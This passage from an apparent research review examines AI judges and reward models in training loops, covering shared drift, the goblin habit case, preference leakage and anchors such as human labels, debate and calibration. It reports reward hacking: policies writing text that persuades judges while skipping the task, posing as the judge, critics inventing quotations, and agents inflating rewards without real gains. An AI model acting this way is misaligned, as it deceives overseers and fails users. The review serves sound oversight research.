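The competing method is called SAVE. It keeps judge and policy separate, and has the judge label the policy's fresh samples with its own scores. The judge, a 3-billion-parameter reward model, has an extra output that predicts the average score of the policy's answers to a given prompt. This prediction, $V(x)$, serves as a dividing line. For each answer, the method computes

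$$a(x,y)=R(x,y)-V(x),$$

where $R$ is the judge's score. It treats answers above the line as good and those below it as bad, then trains the judge to move both groups further from the line.

In the hedging example, if the judge gives the needless hedge 3 points and "100 °C" 1 point, and the threshold is 2, the hedge counts as good and the plain answer as bad. One gradient descent step on each score, with a step size of 1, widens the gap from 2 points to about 2.5. A filter discards answers close to the threshold because their labels are considered unreliable, but it keeps confident mistakes. The filter also loosens during training, and under the paper's formula it eventually lets every answer through.

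According to one theoretical argument, the policy acts as a useful opponent for the judge. Under certain conditions, training the policy to get high scores also makes it produce answers on which the judge's loss is high, and the judge then trains to reduce that loss. But the loss measures how well the judge separates the answers by its own labels. Reducing it makes the judge more decisive, which improves accuracy only where those labels were right.

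Even so, the judge improved a little. The table shows results with the 4-billion-parameter policy, averaged over six benchmarks and on PPE Preference alone, the only one of them meant to test agreement with preferences.

| Judge | Average of six benchmarks | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0 | 68.4 |
| Further training on fixed preference data | 76.4 | 68.5 |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.5 | 67.8 |
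| SAVE with a policy in training | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| Same loop, with the group's mean score as the dividing line | 68.6 | 60.0 |

Fresh samples from a changing policy gave the largest gain, which is consistent with the repair argument. The policy is also a separate model, and its typical answers may give the judge some of the information it has learned. But agreement with preferences barely changed, and with a smaller policy it fell from 68.4 to 67.5.

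The last row shows that the process is fragile. Replacing the learned dividing line with the group's actual mean lowered the judge's score by more than seven points, even though the learned line is trained to predict that mean. The authors take this as proof that the learned line is essential. A developer adopting such a method would want outside labels to check whether their own version performs like the stronger judge or the weaker one.

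When the team used the improved judge to train a new policy from the start, its length-controlled win rate was 54.2%, compared with 53.3% for the policy that had trained alongside the judge. An AI model again judged the responses, and Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that studies with people would be stronger evidence. Wolf and colleagues also got their best results by restarting the policy.

### The goblins

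A habit can also outlast the training run that produced it if developers reuse the model's outputs. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the best-documented case, in which several generations of the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found the mentions concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

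The instructions for Nerdy included "playful use of language", and OpenAI had also trained the model with a reward meant to encourage this style. The company compared the reward's scores for outputs on the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher. Mentioning goblins evidently counted as playful under this reward. The percentage doesn't show how large the advantage was in each dataset, but reinforcement learning can amplify even a small advantage over many updates.

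OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality instructions were present. But as goblin mentions rose with those instructions during training, they rose by almost the same proportion without them. This is another consequence of shared weights, since one network produces every personality.

The second route was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, because OpenAI had used some of the model's outputs as examples. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". The same habit extended to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

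OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to reduce these mentions.

### What the goblin case shows about judges

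In this case, a habit rewarded in one setting spread to others, then appeared in the examples used to train a later model. This is good evidence that a developer can switch off a personality and still have its habits in the next release.

It is less clear how much the reused outputs contributed. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected it too. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would need to train two versions without that reward, one on the filtered examples and one on the unfiltered ones, and it doesn't report doing so.

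OpenAI also doesn't report retraining a reward model on outputs full of goblins. In the loop it describes, rewarded outputs entered the fine-tuning data, which was then used to train the policy. It mentions preference data only as another place where reused outputs could spread a habit. The episode therefore isn't a documented case of shared drift. As far as the published account shows, the reward favoured creatures from the beginning, and the policy learned to mention them.

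Retraining the judge could have made the habit harder to remove. If labellers had enjoyed the goblins, the next judge would have learned from their labels to reward them. If nearly every answer had come to mention goblins, the judge would also have had few comparisons from which to learn not to reward them.

People outside the training process noticed the problem. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 seemed overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the investigation. Such mentions are also unusually easy to count, as are the emojis and stock phrases that Meta monitors. A habit such as needless hedging is harder to find by searching for words, because whether a hedge is needed depends on the answer.

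### When the judge is related to the source of the data

A judge can be biased toward a policy's answers without having trained on them. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a policy on model A's answers, then uses A or a close relative as the judge. The policy has picked up some of A's style, and the judge may reward it for that resemblance. Researchers call this *preference leakage*. It differs from ordinary self-preference because the judge is grading another model's work, but both could result from the judge favoring familiar text.

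Fine-tuning a model on another model's answers passes on traits such as answer length as well as ability. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes how DeepSeek trained its V2.5 model on material from R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and the average answer grew from 769 tokens to 1,510. The extra length probably helped here, but a judge that had also learned from R1 might favour long answers to questions that don't need them.

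A crossed comparison can estimate how much a judge favours a policy trained on its own answers. Researchers train one copy of a policy on answers from model A and another on answers from an unrelated model B, then have both models judge the two copies. For example, judge A might prefer the A-trained copy 60% of the time, while judge B prefers it 44% of the time. If each judge favours the copy trained on its own answers by the same amount, an unbiased judge would prefer the A-trained copy about 52% of the time, and each judge's bias is about 8 percentage points.

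A judge can introduce the same bias earlier, by selecting the training data. For Kimi K2, Moonshot used a language model to check synthetic examples of tool use and kept only those that met the rubrics. If a related model later judges the policy, it will be grading behavior learned from examples that the first model selected. Moonshot does not say which model did the filtering, so this may not have happened with K2. It also added examples from real software environments, where the results of running code could override a judge's preferences.

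Using unrelated models reduces the bias but may not eliminate it, because models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, including text that other models wrote. DeepSeek filters automatically generated pages out of its web data, mainly because training on other models' output can lower quality. Such a filter might also make judges from different companies less alike. The crossed comparison would not detect a bias that A and B share. If both overrated needless hedging by the same amount, the estimated leak would be zero.

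## How to tell correction from shared drift, and what can anchor the loop

To tell correction from shared drift, a developer can save every version of the policy and the judge, then compare the judges' verdicts on the policies' outputs with those of people who had no part in the training. The saved models cost little to run. Human evaluation is expensive, but no cheaper substitute fully replaces it.

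### A test across versions

Suppose a loop has run for three rounds, with judge 1 used to train policy 1, judge 2 to train policy 2, and so on. The developer samples answers from all three policies and the starting policy, using the same prompts and sampling settings. Every judge then compares each trained policy's answers with the starting policy's. The developer records win rates, which are comparable between judges, unlike raw scores.

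People outside the loop make the same comparisons on a sample of the prompts, working from the original instructions. They don't know which policy wrote which answer, and they have enough time and sources to check facts. The developer also records the choices of the loop's own labellers, whose verdicts on each policy's answers train the next judge.

The numbers below are invented. Each is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge or group preferred the trained policy's answer. In the first table, retraining corrects the judge.

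| Answers from | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Labellers | People outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 75 | 62 | 58 | 58 | 57 |
| Policy 2 | 72 | 74 | 67 | 65 | 64 |
| Policy 3 | 70 | 73 | 75 | 72 | 71 |

In the second, judge and policy drift together.

| Answers from | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Labellers | People outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 75 | 76 | 77 | 76 | 57 |
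| Policy 2 | 78 | 81 | 82 | 82 | 52 |
| Policy 3 | 79 | 84 | 87 | 88 | 45 |

The first sign is the gap between the ratings a policy gets from the judge that trained it and from outside raters. This gap shrinks from 18 points to 10 and then 4 in the first table, which shows correction, and grows from 18 to 29 and then 42 in the second, which shows shared drift. The second sign is in the top row of each table, where the answers stay the same and only the judge changes. Under correction, the judges' rating of policy 1 falls from 75 to 58, close to the outside rating of 57. Under shared drift, the later judges rate the same answers slightly higher than judge 1 did.

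The labellers' column helps locate a fault. If the labellers' ratings match those of the people outside but the new judge's scores don't, the judge has failed to learn from its labels, perhaps because it is too small. If each new judge gives the previous policy lower scores but the gap for the newest policy stays at 18 points, policy training is exploiting new errors in the judge as fast as retraining removes old ones.

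Meta's comparison of four reward models on four batches covered about half of this test. It lacked the last column because its labels came from the same annotation process as the reward models' training data.

With 400 outside comparisons per policy, each outside win rate has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 57% to 45%, but a narrow problem could go unnoticed. If 5% of prompts are about settled facts, a policy that hedges needlessly on all of them can lower its overall win rate by at most 5 points. The developer therefore needs a separate set of prompts for each principle that matters.

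The outside panel's standard can change too. Recruiting new people each round limits habituation, and having them relabel some pairs from round one shows whether the standard has changed. Some prompts should also stay the same throughout, because otherwise a change in what users ask could look like a change in the policy. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to describe a fixed judge that loses agreement with people because the cases it sees have changed.

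### Why rising scores and agreeing judges settle nothing

A developer who saw only the judges' columns in the invented tables would probably prefer the loop that had drifted. In that loop, each successive policy's win rate with its own judge rises from 75 to 87, while under correction it stays at about 75. The drifting judges also agree more closely with one another, differing by at most 8 points on the same policy, while the corrected judges differ by as much as 17. Successive judges usually share a base model and most of their training labels, so they would tend to agree whether or not they were right.

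Real experiments have produced the same kind of misleading score. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on school maths problems against frozen AI judges. The judges saw each problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. The table shows how the policies' answers to 200 unseen problems changed over 150 training steps.

| Policy size | Source of reward | Judge accepts | Actually correct |
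|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| 1.5 billion | correct answers | – | 61% → 65% |

Rewarding the larger policy for correct answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points on a bigger set of 500 problems, so the training recipe could improve it. Even that reward produced no clear gain for the smaller policy, so the judges may not be the reason it failed to improve.

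A larger judge from the same family accepted fewer wrong answers. By the last third of training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 47% of the smaller policy's wrong answers, while the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 99%. But size doesn't reliably predict the acceptance rate across families. Llama and OLMo judges of about the same size as the larger Qwen judge accepted 76% and 89%.

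Wang also found that even a count of correct answers can be misleading. After 50 steps of training against the 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's accuracy rose by 13 points when its answers were sampled randomly, but by only 0.4 points when it always chose the most probable next token. Training had mostly made the policy's samples resemble the answers it already favoured. The cross-version test therefore has to use the same sampling settings for every policy, and preferably more than one setting.

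The problem extends beyond AI judges. Batjargal and Tomuro cite a study of self-improving coding agents in which 73.8% of attempts to speed up GPU code raised the reward without a matching improvement on held-out tests.

### Whether a second AI judge is enough

Replacing the people outside the loop with an AI judge from another company would save money, but it helps only to the extent that this judge makes different mistakes from the one inside the loop.

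Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often nine models from seven developers made the same mistakes. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then $k$ judges are worth

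$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. By the same formula two judges are worth 1.44, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. When all nine gave the same label, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong label. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Many of these items are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But Kohli found a similar figure, 2.0 votes, on preference pairs from RewardBench. People's errors are also correlated, but less strongly, with comparable figures of 4.0 to 5.8 on the three sentence datasets. *JuryProbe* (2026) concludes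 that a panel's approval should sometimes trigger a check against sources.

These correlations come from answers that had not been optimized to score well with a judge. Training against a judge can make matters worse, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They tested whether judges that reason before scoring are safer to train against. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its scores. Some of these judges scored immediately, while others, trained on the gold judge's written reasoning, reasoned first. The team then froze each judge and trained policies against it for up to 1,200 steps.

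Policies trained against judges that didn't reason followed the familiar overoptimisation curve. The training judge gave most of them its highest possible score, while the gold judge's scores fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. Policies trained against reasoning judges kept gaining on the gold score, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which is a success by the standard of Gao and colleagues' experiment.

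The researchers then read the outputs and found that a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to write text that persuaded the judge to give it high marks without doing what the user asked. Its reply to a request for a 350-word essay, for example, contained no essay. They found this strategy consistently in more than 100 examples, and repeated changes to the gold judge's instructions did not stop it from working.

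Liu and colleagues state that such outputs also deceive other AI judges. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares answers with those of a fixed baseline model, the policy scored 89.6%, which put an 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a similar policy trained by a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Policies based on two Qwen models did not do as well on this benchmark, so the strategy doesn't always emerge.

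The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers did little to predict how the gold judge would score policies trained against them. On a 100-point scale of agreement with the gold judge, a 14-billion-parameter judge with written criteria but no reasoning reached 89.7, and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 89.3. Policies trained against the first got undeservedly high scores only from that judge, while policies trained against the second also scored well with the gold judge. The gold judge also gave low scores to policies trained against reasoning judges that had not learned from its reasoning. One explanation is that judges trained on the gold judge's reasoning also picked up its weaknesses, so a trick that worked on the small judge also worked on the large one.

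Nobody retrained a judge in this experiment, so it isn't a case of shared drift. But if gpt-oss-120b or GPT-4.1 had supplied the last column of the cross-version test instead of people, this failure would have looked like an improvement.

### What each anchor can fix

An *anchor* is a source of judgement that the loop cannot change. Only some of the options below meet this definition. The others make a judge harder for a policy to exploit or show where the judge makes errors.

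| Option | What it can fix | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from people outside the loop | drift in the judge, the labellers or both | faults in the original instructions, and errors people can't spot in the time they have |
| Checkable results | wrong answers that a program can detect | needless hedging, flattery and other faults the program doesn't check |
| A frozen or slower-changing judge | a standard that moves as quickly as the policy | the judge's existing blind spots |
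| Adversarial search | errors found before the policy exploits them | errors shared by the models used in the search |
| Debate | errors the judge will recognise once a critic points them out | the judge's mistaken reading of an instruction |
| Calibrated uncertainty | overconfident scores | bias in the labels used for calibration |

Foresighted policy optimisation isn't in the table because it takes the labeller's values as given. Meta's ceiling on win rates limits how far a policy can move between labels, but it adds no outside judgement.

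### Labels from people outside

Held-out human labels are the only option that can reveal a shared misreading of "acknowledge uncertainty", because the labellers go back to what the writers meant. A company can collect these labels routinely. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes an AI judge that decides which explanations to show beside recommendations. Each week, human raters label a sample of about 300 explanations, including ones the judge approved, sent for revision or dropped. The sample favours newer items, where the judge is most likely to go wrong.

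During a large online test, the judge's agreement with the raters stayed within the normal range for people. But reading the sample repeatedly turned up failures that the agreement scores did not show, including gaps in the written criteria. So it helps to have people describe what they see as well as choose a winner.

The same system adds each week's labels to the pool it uses for training and validation. This is a sensible way to keep the judge current, but it means the raters who check the judge also supply its training data. If their standard shifts with the system's output, the judge will follow them and the agreement score will stay high. To detect shared drift, a developer needs a second group of raters whose labels never enter that pool.

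Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when an AI judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the human labels required by more than half. Any human labels mixed into training are in addition to these, and the share needed depends on how fast the judge's bias would otherwise grow.

### Frozen and slower-changing judges

A frozen judge can't drift with the policy, but it can be exploited, and it can give lower ratings to better policies. In the invented table for correction, judge 1 rates the three policies 75, 72 and 70, while people outside the loop rate them 57, 64 and 71. In the table for shared drift, judge 1's ratings rise, so anyone who relied on it would get both cases wrong. An old judge can still show that the standard has changed, but someone else has to decide whether the change was good.

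A compromise is to let the judge change slowly. Suppose labellers come to prefer hedging, and in each round the judge closes 20% of the remaining gap to their new standard. It will have made 49% of the change after three rounds and 89% after ten. The delay gives people outside the loop time to notice the drift, but it slows good corrections just as much.

### Searching for the judge's errors

A developer can train a model to look for a reward model's blind spots before the policy finds them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searches for responses that one reward model scores highly but a second scores very differently. The method pairs each of these with an ordinary response from the starting policy and labels the ordinary one as better. It then adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search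 no longer found such responses.

This method can remove some faults early without new human labels. But it searches for answers on which the two reward models disagree, so it is likely to miss faults they share, such as overrating needless hedging. It may also select an unusual but good answer and train the new judge to score it low. People could catch such mistakes by checking a sample of the pairs. When the search stops succeeding, the judge has become robust to that search, but a different one may still find errors.

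### Three experiments that hold different things fixed

Three studies tested ways to keep a policy's feedback reliable during training. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) updated a critic alongside the policy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) had a critic argue against the policy's answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) trained a policy on a judge's estimated probability that each answer was correct.

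| Study | Changes during training | Stays fixed | Use of correct answers or task results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | policy and critic | scoring rules of the tasks | supply the reward |
| Kenton and colleagues | one policy, acting as solver and critic | judge | measure the outcome |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor | policy | judge | calibrate the judge beforehand and measure the outcome |

None of these studies retrained the model or rule that set the reward, so they show how well each method works with a fixed standard, but not whether it would keep a changing standard from drifting.

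### A changing critic with a fixed score

The method in *No More Stale Feedback*, called ECHO, trains agents on tasks such as online shopping, simulated household chores, science experiments and searching for answers. The policy attempts a task, and the task's own scoring rules give the attempt a score $s_0$. A critic writes eight separate criticisms, and the policy tries again with each one. If a new attempt scores $s_1$, the critic's reward for that criticism is

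$$\ln\frac{1-s_0+\eta}{1-s_1+\eta},\qquad \eta=0.1.$$

The critic earns 0.05 when the score rises from 0.10 to 0.15, and 0.29 when it rises from 0.90 to 0.95. The formula therefore encourages the critic to keep looking for small faults in nearly perfect attempts. A plausible-sounding critique earns nothing unless the next attempt scores better.

With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, the average score across the four kinds of task was 77.9, compared with 70.6 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Freezing the critic lowered the average to 69.5. Li and colleagues give the drop as 9.25 points, but their four individual scores imply 8.3. Either way, a critic that didn't keep up with the policy's changing mistakes gave no average improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, freezing the critic lowered the score by 6.0 points.

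This supports updating feedback on fresh samples, and the risk of shared drift is low because the critic's score depends on an external outcome, such as whether a household task was completed. The researchers acknowledge that any error in the external score affects both policy and critic. If the score rewarded a hedging phrase, the critic would learn to recommend that phrase.

*When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan et al., 2026) describes a system that divides the work in a similar way but doesn't train any model weights. The system rewrites its criteria as an agent's weaknesses change, then uses them to revise the agent's instructions, memory and tools. It accepts a revision only if the agent's score on a separate set of tasks rises by more than a fixed threshold. With one of the two models tested, the agent succeeded on 53.7% of unseen tasks, compared with 49.2% for the best competing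 method.

A developer could apply the same test to a retrained judge, accepting it only if it predicts outside human labels better than the old one. The developer would need to replace those labels regularly, because repeatedly selecting judges on the same labels eventually overfits the judges to them.

### Debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the ordinary version, the policy wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct. The reward, $r$, was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic that argued against the solution and received a reward of $1-r$.

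The correct answers served only to measure the result, except in a comparison run that used them as the reward.

| Training | Highest accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as reward | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, and the judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising, and the policy increasingly wrote comments posing as the judge. Debate's stability is valuable because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

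Kenton and colleagues ran a small test that pitted solvers against critics from nearby stages of training. Both roles improved early on, then levelled off at about the same time as accuracy. The test showed no clear sign that solvers and critics were cycling through the same strategies.

The critic can also exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every prompt. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic often made up quotations and the judge believed them. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable. The researchers think exploiting the judge is the default result of debate training unless something restrains the players.

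They also expect debate to scale to more capable models better than retraining the reward model would. Their study used only frozen judges, so this remains a conjecture.

The judge determines how much debate could help with an instruction such as "acknowledge uncertainty". If a response hedges about the boiling point of water at sea level, a critic could point out that nobody doubts it. That would lower the response's score if the judge checks whether the doubt is real. But a judge that has come to apply the principle as "contains hedging phrases" would still prefer the hedged response, even while rating the critic's point as correct.

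### Calibrated uncertainty

A calibrated judge gives probabilities that match how often it is right. Of all the answers to which it gives an 80% chance of being correct, about 80% should be. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, two researchers at FuturixAI tested whether their company's own judge, built on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, stayed calibrated while a policy trained against it. They adjusted the judge's raw probability $p$ with

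$$r=\sigma\!\left(a\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b\right),$$

where $\sigma$ turns the result back into a probability. They fitted $a=1.036$ and $b=-0.556$ to 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then froze the judge. With these values, a raw probability of 0.80 becomes 0.71.

A 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained on this reward improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. Training on the correct answers gave 76.9%, and random rewards gave 72.8%. On the policy's own changing answers, the average gap between the judge's stated probability and the true success rate was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the original Qwen model in the same role. Using the less calibrated Qwen judge still raised the policy to 75.5%, and the difference between the two trained policies was within the noise.

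The judge's calibration didn't hold everywhere. In a run on problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy finished behind one trained on the correct answers, though not by a clear margin. On programming answers from other models, the judge was right only 74% of the time when its raw probability was above 0.9. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about 100 labelled examples from each such area. They ran each experiment once, with one policy and only on maths.

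When people are part of the loop, the best use of calibrated uncertainty may be to choose which cases they label. Sending uncertain cases to another AI judge can fail badly. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tried a second model on items where its main safety judge was unsure whether a response was a refusal, and the second model was right on only 27% to 37% of them, which is worse than random guessing.

Calibration also depends on whose labels define "correct". If labellers prefer a needlessly hedged answer to a plain one 90% of the time, a judge that gives the hedged answer a 90% chance of winning is perfectly calibrated to those labellers, even though other people might prefer the plain answer just as often.

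### Paying for outside judgement

The cross-version test with three rounds and 400 comparisons per policy needs 1,200 outside labels. If each label takes ten minutes of careful checking, the total is 200 hours, and technical answers may need experts who are hard to find. The developer may already have trained the next policy by the time the results arrive. Keeping the previous policy and judge lets the developer go back to them.

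Part of the outside sample has to be random. Spending the whole budget on cases where the judge's confidence is low or several judges disagree finds ordinary errors efficiently, but it misses shared drift, where the judge's confidence is high and the labellers agree with it. If judge 3 assigns a 95% chance of winning to needlessly hedged answers, a rule that sends people only the cases below 80% will never send them those answers.

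Keeping the outside panel's instructions fixed also preserves any mistakes in them. The participants in Shankar and colleagues' study who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have been right to do so. If they were, comparison with a panel still applying the old rule would have made the improvement look like drift. A growing gap between the judge and the panel shows that the standard has moved, but people still have to decide which standard is better.

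If researchers change the panel's instructions, having the panel label one batch under both versions will keep them from mistaking the effect of the new wording for a decline in the next policy.
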